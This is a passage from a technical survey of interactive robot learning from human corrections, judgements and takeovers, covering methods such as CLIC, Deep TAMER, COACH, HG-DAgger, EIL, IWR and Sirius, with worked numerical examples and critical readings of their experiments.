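The policy moves away from 0.4 but still gives 0.1 three times the probability of −0.2, because the correction doesn't distinguish between them. Separating the two takes another press. Li and colleagues also tried treating all actions in the set alike, regardless of their current probabilities. This worked much worse, probably because a set may contain many bad actions as well as good ones.

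A simpler version, CLIC-Explicit, outputs a single action. Its loss is zero whenever that action is closer to the preferred point than to the rejected one. If the policy now outputs −0.2, the old correction from 0.4 to 0.2 has no effect. Squared error, which D-COACH uses, would pull the action back towards 0.2.

Li and colleagues prove that, in any one state, the overlap of the sets eventually contains only good actions. For this to hold, the policy must keep some chance of trying every action still in the overlap, the teacher must have some chance of correcting each bad one, and every set must contain at least one good action. The proof also assumes that the good actions form one connected region and that corrections keep arriving in the same state. A robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so in practice the method relies on the network to generalize corrections to similar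 states.

### What CLIC achieved

The main experiments used a simulated teacher, a scripted expert, on four robot tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, fitting a square nut on a peg, moving a can, and lifting an object with two arms. The teacher could correct every second robot action if that action was far enough from its own. When it gave only directions, the version of CLIC with cones succeeded 93 per cent of the time on average, compared with 65 per cent for CLIC-Explicit and 39 per cent for the D-COACH baseline. That baseline was actually BD-COACH, which has a remedy for old labels. Diffusion Policy, which treated the made-up points as exact targets, succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time.

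The gap between 93 and 39 overstates what the sets contribute, because the more successful version also has a more expressive policy. CLIC-Explicit and BD-COACH are a fairer comparison because both output a single action. CLIC-Explicit did better on three tasks, but on the square nut task it succeeded 6.5 per cent of the time, while BD-COACH succeeded 24 per cent of the time. CLIC with balls instead of cones scored zero on all four tasks, because a small ball around a made-up point usually misses the right action.

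Sets also helped when the simulated teacher gave specific actions that contained random errors. CLIC with cones averaged 91 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for Diffusion Policy. When the actions had no errors, the two were about equal, at 95 and 96 per cent. However, Li and colleagues chose different cone settings for clean and noisy feedback, and someone teaching a real robot may not know in advance how accurate they will be.

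People gave directions in two tests on a real robot arm. In one, the arm had to catch a ball swinging on a string, which moves too fast for a person to demonstrate the catch with ordinary controls. After 74 minutes of training, the arm caught the ball on the first attempt 40 per cent of the time and always by the second. In the other, the arm poured marbles from a bottle into a bowl. The teacher gave exact actions for the first 15 or so attempts, then switched to directions for fine adjustments, and the success rate reached 90 per cent after 40 minutes. Neither test included another method, so the evidence that CLIC learns better from directions than other methods comes entirely from simulated teachers.

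The energy-based version is also slow to train, taking about 200 milliseconds per training step, compared with 13 for CLIC-Explicit. CLIC learns nothing from periods when the teacher gives no feedback.

### Sets for longer actions and uncorrected experience

*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (SDP; Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to diffusion policies that plan a short sequence of actions at a time. SDP draws a ball around each of the teacher's actions in the sequence. It then samples sequences from the policy, moves any action that falls outside its ball to the teacher's action, and trains the policy on the result. With noisy feedback from a simulated teacher, SDP succeeded 87 per cent of the time, Diffusion Policy 71 per cent and CLIC 61 per cent. CLIC had easily beaten Diffusion Policy in its own tests with noisy feedback, but those used exact object positions instead of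 images and a different way of controlling the robot. How much a set helps evidently depends on the policy and the set-up. After training on the same human demonstrations and corrections, SDP succeeded in 35 of 40 trials on the hardest version of a real insertion task, and Diffusion Policy in 23. However, SDP needs takeovers and can't learn from corrections that give only a direction.

*Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) extends SDP to the experience that CLIC does not use. Its method, SeRA, runs later versions of the policy on earlier states where the teacher did not intervene. If their actions agree, that action becomes the centre of a ball whose radius is the distance to the robot's original action. On a real tomato-picking task with the same human feedback, SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and SDP in 8. A version without the new labels, which only made better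 use of short corrections, succeeded in 12.

SeRA uses balls because the later policies can agree and still be wrong. In a simulated assembly task, shrinking the balls almost to single points cut the success rate from 99 to 36 per cent.

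## Feedback that only judges: Deep TAMER and actor-critic COACH

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) learns from evaluative feedback alone, so the teacher judges actions without indicating the direction in which to correct them. The learner predicts how the teacher would judge each possible action, then takes the one with the best predicted judgment.

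### Predicting the teacher's judgement

A reinforcement learning agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to a reward. Knox and Stone assume that a human teacher already considers an action's later effects when judging it. For example, a teacher who presses "bad" as a car drifts is thinking of the ditch ahead. The learner therefore only needs a model *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) that predicts the teacher's judgement of action *a* in state *s*. It can train this model by supervised learning, without adding up future judgements. If the teacher presses nothing, the model stays as it is, because the teacher may be satisfied or may not be watching.

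The table shows how this could work in the driving example with only three possible actions. The starting predictions are invented, "bad" counts as −1, and each judgement moves the prediction 30 per cent of the way towards that judgement's value.

| | Right 0.4 | Straight on | Left 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting predictions | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After "bad" for right 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
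| After "bad" for straight on | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.10 |

The learner now steers left without having tried any random actions. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) found that learners usually explore enough this way, because a teacher who keeps rejecting an action eventually lowers its predicted feedback below another action's. This would not be enough if the teacher had never thought of the best action. The predictions don't need to match the teacher's numerical feedback, as long as they rank the actions correctly.

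Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris and 19 trained it on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. At least a quarter of the teachers on each task couldn't program. The Tetris learners trained on human judgements cleared 66 lines on average by their third game, when most of the automatic methods in the comparison had learned almost nothing. The best of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the human teachers had stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the learner further.

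### Deep TAMER and the delay problem

The original TAMER used a linear model and features that someone had designed for the task. Deep TAMER replaces the linear model with a neural network that works from screen images. It trains the network with a weighted squared loss:

loss = *w* × (*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) − *h*)²

Here *h* is the teacher's judgement and *w* is the probability that the teacher meant this action, given how long ago it happened. Warnell and colleagues treated every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely, so in the driving example *w* is 0.2 ÷ 3.8, or about 0.05, for each of the 19 steering actions in that window and zero for all others. A press of "bad" therefore lowers the predictions for all 19, including any that the teacher was happy with. The method needs many judgements from the teacher, so that harmless actions also fall in the windows before presses of "good".

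TAMER's looser rule for fast tasks required only that the weighted sum of the predictions in the window match the judgement, so one very low prediction could offset several high ones. Warnell and colleagues expected Deep TAMER's rule to work better because a teacher judges individual actions.

Like D-COACH, Deep TAMER has a frozen, pretrained encoder, which reduces the two latest screen images from 51,200 numbers to 100. It therefore uses the judgements to train only a small network, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each action. People gave a judgement about once every 25 time steps, typically around 1,000 in a 15-minute session. Deep TAMER replayed old judgements every 10 steps, as D-COACH does, but never deleted any.

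### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

In Atari Bowling, the player moves up or down, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. Nine people taught Deep TAMER to play. Each first played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained an untrained agent for 15 minutes. Another nine people did the same with the original TAMER.

Deep TAMER's average score passed the teachers' average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) lists the tester's average as 154.8 out of a possible 270, compared with 23.1 for random play. All nine learners did at least as well as the person who taught them, and six did better. The original TAMER learned nothing useful, probably because a linear model can't extract much useful information from screen images.

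Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, also learned nothing useful in 15 minutes, as expected. Even after days of training, methods of this type had only reached scores between 35 and 70. Warnell and colleagues suspect that they struggle because the game gives rewards too rarely. Deep TAMER also beat the best earlier result, from a method that learned from human demonstrations as well as rewards. A year later, *Observe and Look Further* (2018) reported a higher score of 178.3 for a method that uses demonstrations, compared with 146.5 for an average human and 30.2 for a related method without demonstrations. Human help, whether judgements or demonstrations, seems to matter a great deal in this game.

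Bowling also suits judgement unusually well, because only a few decisions affect the score and anyone can see how many pins fell. The teachers waited to see the pins fall, so their feedback usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues tried a different assumption about delay with eight more people, using a curve that peaks early and puts only about 1 per cent of its weight on actions more than two seconds old. The learners did worse because this curve gave almost no weight to the decisions the teachers were judging. The right window depends on when the result of an action becomes visible, as well as on how quickly people react.

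The window doesn't always matter this much. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which adds judgements to imitation learning from recorded data, compared windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds on a navigation task. Success rates were 69, 71 and 76 per cent, but they varied far more between evaluations than between windows.

Warnell and colleagues chose most of the other settings by intuition and tested only this one game, because sessions with people are expensive. The study shows that human judgements can be enough for an agent to learn from raw images, but it gives little evidence about tasks where every step matters and the consequences are harder to see.

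### The same step, judged differently

TAMER treats a judgement as a fact about an action in a state, but teachers' standards change. Knox and Stone noted in 2008 that people expect more as the learner improves, and they recommended models that give recent feedback more weight. Deep TAMER's buffer instead gives a judgement from the first minute as much weight as one from the last.

MacGlashan and colleagues argued that this change is part of what the teacher is communicating, and designed an experiment to show it. People recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step they rated the dog on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (generous praise). They didn't know that the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it walked straight through the green squares ("bad"), took a detour around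 them ("alright"), or took the best route ("good"). In the third round every dog took the detour. The table gives the ratings for the first step of that round, which was the same for everyone.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 points. Still, a model that predicts one fixed judgement for each state and action can't account for the same step receiving both praise and criticism.

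### Judgements as advantages

The advantage function behaves in much the same way, because it compares an action with what the learner usually does. In the driving example, steering right was worth 5 points and steering left 18; suppose driving straight on is worth 10. If the learner always steers right, driving straight on has an advantage of 10 − 5 = +5. Once the learner always steers left, the advantage falls to 10 − 18 = −8. A teacher whose feedback follows the advantage will praise driving straight on at first and criticise it later.

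The advantage also explains why teachers press less as training goes on, since a good action's advantage falls to zero once the learner reliably takes it. (Tired teachers also press less, which is why MacGlashan and colleagues wanted the dog experiment as stronger evidence.)

The feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet people gave it −18.3 on average. They may have been comparing it with the best route as well as with its own past. The experiment is stronger evidence that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour than that feedback equals the advantage.

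Actor-critic COACH builds on the stronger claim. Ordinary actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, with the help of a critic, which estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. In COACH the person replaces the critic:

change in the policy's parameters = α × *f* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here *f* is the person's feedback, α is a learning rate, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The last term is a gradient, the direction of parameter change that makes that action more likely. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, and negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction.

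Suppose a policy steers left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8, and a single number in the network determines both probabilities. With α = 0.5, one "good" after a left turn raises the probability of left to about 0.27, while one "bad" after a right turn raises it only to about 0.22. Feedback on a rare action has more effect, which compensates for the teacher having fewer chances to judge it.

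If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates follow the gradient of the expected total reward, and the policy settles at a local optimum. To give the exact advantage, the teacher would need to know the policy's action probabilities, but in practice the teacher estimates them by watching the agent.

### Traces, and a robot that forgot

A robot may act 30 times a second, far too fast for a person to judge each action. COACH therefore keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of recent gradients in which older ones gradually fade:

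*e* = λ*e* + ∇ log π(*a* | *s*), using the action from *d* steps ago

change in the policy's parameters = α × *f* × *e*

The delay *d* allows for the teacher's reaction time, and λ sets how fast the trace fades. MacGlashan and colleagues used *d* = 6 on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so the delay was about 0.2 seconds. The buttons for +1 and −1 used λ = 0.95, which gives an action from one second earlier about a fifth of the weight of the newest. A button for +4 used λ = 0.9999, which keeps more than 80 per cent of the weight for an action from a minute earlier, so the teacher could praise a whole performance as well as the last moment.

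One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. For one behaviour, the researcher trained the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that built on earlier lessons, and it tended to forget what it had learned.

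MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to the way TAMER uses numbers. Suppose rapid presses of "good" add up to 10, so that TAMER predicts 10 for staying still and 5 for moving forward. The teacher later presses "good" once for staying still. TAMER moves its prediction toward 1, and after a few such updates it may drop below 5, so that praise for staying still makes the robot move forward. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. The problem in this example depends on adding presses together, and a button with a single fixed value would avoid it. But feedback that changes from "good" to "bad" as standards rise would still raise the predictions at first and lower them later.

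The TurtleBot results come from a single expert teacher and hand-designed image features, so they show what the algorithm can do more than what an ordinary owner would achieve with it.

### Deep COACH in Minecraft

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images. Deep COACH also starts with a frozen encoder, trained on 10,000 images from a random policy, but it changes three other parts of the algorithm.

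- The buffer stores short windows of experience in place of single actions. Each window holds up to ten steps and ends with a judgement. With λ = 0.35, the last action has full weight, the one before it about a third, and the one before that about an eighth.
- When the algorithm replays a window, it multiplies each gradient by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time. This reduces the influence of actions the policy would now rarely take.
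- A bonus for entropy, or randomness, keeps the probabilities close together, so a few judgements are enough to change which action comes out on top. The learner always takes the top action, because teachers find random behaviour hard to judge, even though the theory behind the update requires random sampling.

Replay fits poorly with COACH's premise that feedback depends on the learner's current policy. The probability ratio corrects for a change in how often the learner takes an action, but it doesn't update the trainer's judgement of that action. If "good" meant "better than what you were doing ten minutes ago", it may no longer apply once the learner has improved.

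The tests took place in a square room in Minecraft, where the learner could move forward, turn left or turn right. One task was to find a gold block in the middle, and the other was to keep walking clockwise around the edge. Two of the researchers acted as teachers and slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 judgements. Most early judgements were negative, and the teachers gave fewer as the behaviour improved.

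Deep TAMER also learned to reach the gold block reliably, but needed many more judgements before its behaviour began to change. On the walk around the room, it often stopped and sometimes got stuck alternating between left and right turns. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the alternation to overlapping windows, which meant that a judgement intended for a left turn also reached the right turn just before it. Deep TAMER sometimes forgot the task and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses, when it cut across the middle of the room, but it almost always corrected itself after a few more updates.

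The comparison favours Deep COACH in several ways. The teachers had designed it and chose its settings after a long informal search. They gave Deep TAMER a window of 0.2 to 2 seconds, half as long as in Bowling but long enough to cover several turns. There were only five runs of the first task and three of the second. They did not test Deep COACH on Bowling, where Deep TAMER had done well and a long window was an advantage. Arumugam and colleagues left a study with ordinary users to later work and did not claim that most people would succeed.

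People also make mistakes, and a method that needs fewer than 100 judgements has little chance to average out the errors. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) adapts Deep COACH to feedback that is often wrong. On the pole-balancing task, it needed about 35 pieces of pretraining feedback to perform well at 30 per cent noise, and 40 at 40 per cent noise. A version that kept training its noise filter during learning needed 25 at 30 per cent noise.

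### When teachers mean something else: E-COACH

Not every teacher gives feedback that resembles an advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) consider two alternatives. A teacher might reward each step by how desirable its immediate result is, or give 1 when the action matches the one the teacher intended and 0 when it doesn't. The researchers argue that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy with either kind of feedback because it ignores discounting.

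A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step of delay. Suppose going left earns 4 points now and 10 on the next step, while going right earns 10 now and nothing afterwards. Left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it learns to go left even if the task's true discount factor is 0.5 and left is worth only 9.

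E-COACH, short for episodic COACH, multiplies the feedback at step *t* of each attempt by γ to the power *t*, and lets the trace accumulate without fading. An action at step 3 then receives credit for the feedback at steps 3, 4, 5 and so on, with weights γ³, γ⁴, γ⁵. These add up to γ³ times the discounted total from step 3 onwards, which is what a standard policy-gradient method uses. If the feedback is an advantage, the later terms average out to zero, so they don't change the average update. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of feedback, although possibly to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but a nearby policy is better.

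E-COACH did well with all three kinds of programmed feedback in a simulated grid world. TAMER did badly when the feedback was an immediate reward, because it doesn't account for future rewards, and had some difficulty with advantages. The experiment left out the original COACH, so it doesn't show how much the repair helps. The proofs require consistent feedback, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom give immediate rewards of this sort. The analysis matters most for a designer who tells teachers how to give feedback, because the instructions need to match the algorithm.

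### Continuous ratings from fifty people

Until recently, most studies of real-time judgements had fewer than ten teachers, often including the researchers. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 adults with no experience of the tasks or the algorithms. Instead of pressing buttons, the teachers moved a mouse up and down a scale while they watched, which gave a rating for every action. Because the ratings are continuous, GUIDE can correct for the teachers' delay simply by shifting all the ratings back by a fixed time, 2 seconds in a modified Bowling game and 1 second in two maze tasks.

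GUIDE adds each rating to the task's own reward and trains an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the sum. TAMER and COACH had both rejected treating feedback as reward in this way. Meanwhile, a second network learns to imitate the teacher's ratings, and after 10 minutes it supplies them instead of the teacher.

In the mazes, where the learner had to find a treasure or catch a moving opponent, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of the same algorithm without a teacher. Averaged over all 50 teachers, it was also up to 40 points higher than that of a version of Deep TAMER that Zhang and colleagues had adapted to continuous actions. In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally. GUIDE's lead over Deep TAMER doesn't show which interpretation of human judgement is better, because GUIDE received the task's reward as well as the ratings, while Deep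 TAMER learned from feedback alone, through a different interface. The 15 people who scored highest on tests of skills such as mental rotation trained better learners, a difference that a study with two expert teachers could not have found.

Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Pref-GUIDE* and found nearly identical clips that the same person had rated very differently at different times. Changing standards or lapses of attention could explain this. Their method avoids the problem by comparing only ratings given within the same five seconds. If a teacher becomes stricter and rates everything 0.3 lower, the difference between two neighbouring clips stays the same. Ten consecutive ratings give 45 pairs. The method treats very small differences as ties, then trains a reward model to predict which clip in each pair the teacher preferred.

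With the 15 high-scoring teachers, the comparisons worked better than GUIDE's imitated ratings on all three tasks, but with all 50 they did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Letting the 50 reward models vote on each pair solved this, and in both mazes the result beat a detailed reward function designed by experts. However, the vote requires 10 minutes of feedback from each of 50 people, or more than eight hours per maze task, compared with the 10 minutes that any one learner received directly.

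### A judgement compared with an action label

Suppose the car has 21 possible steering values, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.1. A corrective action label identifies one of them. If the car steers 0.4 to the right, pressing "left" leaves 14 possible values, and pressing "bad" leaves 20. A network will apply some of the penalty to neighbouring values, so the teacher won't have to reject them one by one, but the search is still much longer. The experiments with buttons mostly avoided this difficulty by offering few actions: four in Bowling, five on the TurtleBot and three in Minecraft.

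A label also stays valid longer than a judgement. Steering −0.2 remains the right response to an image however the learner drives, but a teacher may have rated driving straight on as "good" only because the learner was doing something worse at the time. Old judgements are therefore riskier to replay than old labels from a competent teacher.

But a teacher can judge an action without knowing the correct one. Six of the nine Bowling teachers trained a player better than themselves, which they would have been unlikely to do by supplying the actions from their own play. Unlike an action label alone, a judgement can also express how much a mistake matters, if the scale allows it. These studies don't establish which kind of feedback makes better use of a teacher's time. Warnell and colleagues took the demonstration method's Bowling score from an earlier paper, and none of the other experiments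 had the same people spend equal time judging actions and supplying them.

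## Human takeovers: HG-DAgger and the use of takeover data

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues published in 2018, collects its corrective labels only from takeovers.

### How HG-DAgger works

1. Train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let this policy drive while a person watches.
3. When the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, they take the wheel and steer it back to safety.
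4. The person hands back control, and the learner drives on.
5. After several runs, add the state-action pairs from the takeovers to the dataset, discard the learner's own driving, and train the next policy on everything collected so far.

The action that reaches the controls is

executed action = *g* × person's action + (1 − *g*) × learner's action

where the gate *g* is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise. DAgger sets *g* by a weighted coin toss at every step, but here the person sets it and keeps control for as long as they want. The method only works where a person can spot danger and react in time.

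Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the learner had to weave between stationary cars placed about 30 metres apart. The learner received seven numbers, such as its speed and its distance from each edge of the lane, and chose a steering angle and a speed. In simulation, policies trained with HG-DAgger left the road and hit cars less often than those trained with DAgger or behaviour cloning on the same number of labels. But as the learner improves, the person has to watch for longer to collect the same number of takeover labels.

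The researchers then tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. In about a kilometre of driving, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle over a similar distance, and HG-DAgger's did neither in its test. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving to establish a difference.

HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for judging where the finished policy is risky. The policy is an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs differ most in unfamiliar states. Its "doubt" is the square root of the sum of the squared variances of its outputs. For example, variances of 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed give a doubt of 0.05. The algorithm records the doubt at each takeover and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. With 40 takeovers, it uses the last ten, because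 the policies at that stage were most like the final one.

Kelly and colleagues checked the threshold in simulation by starting the finished policy from similar positions above and below it. The policy had about one collision every 1,650 metres when it started below the threshold and about one every 130 metres when it started above. They used the threshold only to assess the policy, whereas learner-gated methods use such measures to start a takeover.

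### What the learner's own driving reveals

HG-DAgger learns how the person recovers, but not what made the recovery necessary. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a fork where the left branch leads to a bad spot at which the expert always takes over, and the right branch is safe. The takeover data contain only the expert's action at the bad spot. A learner that always goes left and then copies the recovery perfectly has no training error, yet the expert still has to take over every time. The initial demonstrations would probably show the expert going right, but they may not cover every such choice.

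Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) also uses the timing of takeovers. If the person leaves the learner alone, its actions are presumably good enough, even if the person would have acted differently. If the person takes over, the last few steps were presumably bad. EIL gives each action a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) and always chooses the action with the lowest score. The score only has to satisfy three constraints, which use a fixed threshold *B* to separate good enough from bad. Unlike the Q-function described earlier, it doesn't estimate total reward.

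| Data | Constraint | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's steps, except those just before a takeover | *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B* | max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *B*) |
| Learner's last steps before a takeover | *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B* | max(0, *B* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)) |
| Person's steps during a takeover | *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′) for every other action *a*′ | Σ max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′)) |

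Training minimises the sum of these penalties, with a weight λ on the penalty for the person's steps. Suppose *B* = 0 and the learner steered 0.4 to the right just before the takeover, an action with a score of −0.3. The penalty is 0.3, so training raises the score. The person then steers −0.2, which has a score of 0.1, while driving straight has −0.1 and steering right has −0.3. The penalty for this step is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and training changes the scores until the person's action has the lowest.

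Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. They counted the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The table shows how many steps each method needed, with a human expert, before the car could turn right without collisions, and how jerky the steering was after all the training.

| Driver | Expert's steps | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
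| Behaviour cloning | Not achieved after 1,680 | Not achieved after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human expert | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with fewer labels and half as much driving, but it weaved. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to a dataset of mostly sharp recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where the expert did not intervene. In simulation, where a program decided when to take over, EIL needed the fewest steps by either count, so the evidence for its advantage in label efficiency comes from a simulated teacher.

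The researchers also varied how readily the programmed expert took over. Learning was slower when the expert stepped in at the slightest error, because the learner met less varied situations, and also when it almost never stepped in. In another simulated test, the expert could judge similar-looking states as either good or bad, and both EIL and HG-DAgger improved quickly and then stopped improving. People are also unlikely to be perfectly consistent, so *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models how a person decides whether to take over, and uses both the takeovers and their absence to train the policy. Other methods use takeovers to learn value functions.

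### Changing the weight of each sample

Discarding the learner's own driving creates another problem. The next policy may behave quite differently from the last one and make new mistakes, for which the dataset has no corrections. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which trains the policy to imitate both the learner's steps and the takeovers. The learner's steps keep the new policy close to the old one, so it tends to reach the situations where the person has shown what to do.

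The learner's steps usually far outnumber the person's, so IWR gives each takeover step the weight

α = number of learner steps ÷ number of takeover steps

With 900 learner steps and 100 takeover steps, α = 9, and each group supplies half of the training signal. In practice, the algorithm draws equal numbers of samples from the two groups and minimises the sum of their squared errors:

loss = ‖π(*s*_I) − *a*_I‖² + ‖π(*s*_R) − *a*_R‖²

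Here I marks a takeover sample and R marks a sample of the robot's own actions. Mandlekar and colleagues expected this to help in "bottlenecks", such as fitting a coffee pod into its holder, where only a precise sequence of actions works. People tend to take over just before a bottleneck and hand back control just after it.

The operators controlled a simulated robot arm over the internet by moving a smartphone. One operator taught it to thread a rod through a ring, and three taught it to use a coffee machine. Each started with 30 demonstrations. The operators then provided the same number of additional human-controlled steps for every method, either as full demonstrations or as takeovers spread over three rounds. The table gives the final success rates in per cent.

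| Training | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| IWR | 87.3 | 87.5 |

On the threading task, keeping the learner's steps without changing the weights gave only 74.7 per cent, so the gain depended on the weighting. IWR still reached 87.3 and 85.6 per cent when Mandlekar and colleagues trained it on the data collected with HG-DAgger, so its advantage didn't come from better data. The absolute rates are somewhat inflated, because each is an average of the best result from each training run. The comparison also leaves out the time the operators spent watching.

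IWR has an obvious weakness. It trains the policy to repeat everything the learner did, including the mistakes that led to a takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, address this with Sirius, which sorts steps into four classes and chooses what share of the training signal each should have. The weight of a sample in class *c* is

*w* = *P*\*(*c*) ÷ *P*(*c*)

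where *P*(*c*) is the class's share of the data and *P*\*(*c*) is its target share. Takeovers get half of the signal, steps just before a takeover get none, and demonstrations keep their original share. The rest goes to the learner's other steps. The table works this out for an invented dataset.

| Class | Share of data | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 10% | 10% | 1 |
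| Takeover | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Learner's other steps | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

"Just before" means the previous 15 actions, because the operator took about two seconds to react. Reaction times vary between people, so another operator might need a different window.

After three rounds, Sirius outperformed IWR on two simulated and two real manipulation tasks. Liu and colleagues report gains of 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on the real robot over the best earlier methods. In simulation, the policy did worse when they removed the special weight for any class, or when takeovers made up much more or less than half of the training signal. The real-robot result is less certain because it comes from one training run per method and 32 trials. Each task also had only one operator, who had to watch the robot constantly.

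Takeovers were also useful for deciding which data to keep. Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 attempts at the task and deleted those with the fewest takeovers first. On the simulated nut-assembly task, this kept 15 per cent of the data but worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast.

Including the learner's own steps doesn't always help. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that it made policies worse on two real tasks, probably because the learner's unaided attempts were poorer than in simulation. They replaced those steps with the original demonstrations.

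### How takeovers can hurt, and gentler corrections

A takeover instantly replaces one controller with another. If a robot is pressing a part into place, the person is unlikely to match its force immediately, so the arm may jerk. Remote controls add a delay, and the person may need a moment to adjust. The recording then contains movements that nobody intended, and the learner trains on them as if they were correct.

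Another problem is that long takeovers yield labels mostly from states far from the learner's own. If the teacher in the running example takes the wheel on the bend and drives the rest of the lap, most of the new labels are ordinary demonstrations from the middle of the lane. In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) reduce this gap after recording. They estimate how far the policy tends to stray from the expert's path, then generate artificial starting points about that far from the path, with actions that lead back to it. In simulation, with a program as the expert, this worked as well as the best noise level they could have found by trial and error.

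Another remedy is to keep the policy running during the correction. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, attach a handle to the end of a robot arm. The person pushes on it while the robot continues its planned movement, and the arm gives way like a stiff spring, by about a centimetre for a push of 10 newtons. The person can feel the movement the policy is commanding and can't easily push the arm far from its usual states.

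The label here is the difference between the corrected movement and the planned one. In the driving example, the policy steers 0.4 and the teacher wants −0.2, so the label is −0.6. A small additional network, called a residual policy, learns to predict such differences:

executed action = original policy's action + predicted correction

The original policy stays unchanged. The residual policy also trains on stretches without a correction, labelled zero, so that it learns when to do nothing. It trains more often on the moments just after a correction begins, because they show where the policy fails and how to respond.

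Xu and colleagues tested this on standing books up on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys. The original policies had learned from 150 demonstrations per task. With 50 correction episodes per task, the method improved their success rates by over 50 per cent and did better than retraining or fine-tuning the original policy on the same amount of new data. Part of the gain may come from force measurements, which the residual policy receives but the original policy doesn't. The approach is better suited to correcting small errors than to redirecting a policy that is heading for the wrong object.

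*RaC* (2025) keeps the full takeover but has the operator first move the robot back to a familiar state, then demonstrate the part of the task that was going wrong. The policy trains on both movements, so it can learn to back out of a failure and try again. On three real tasks with two robot arms, including hanging a shirt, this outperformed earlier methods with about a tenth of the data collection time.

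Rewinding may mean more work for the operator at first. In *ARMADA* (2025), which also rewinds the robot, people initially intervened more than with Sirius. But after two stages of further training, the intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius.

### Sharing control during the correction

BlenDAgger, which Smith and colleagues published in September 2026, mixes the two sets of commands whenever the person intervenes:

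executed action = (1 − α) × person's action + α × policy's action

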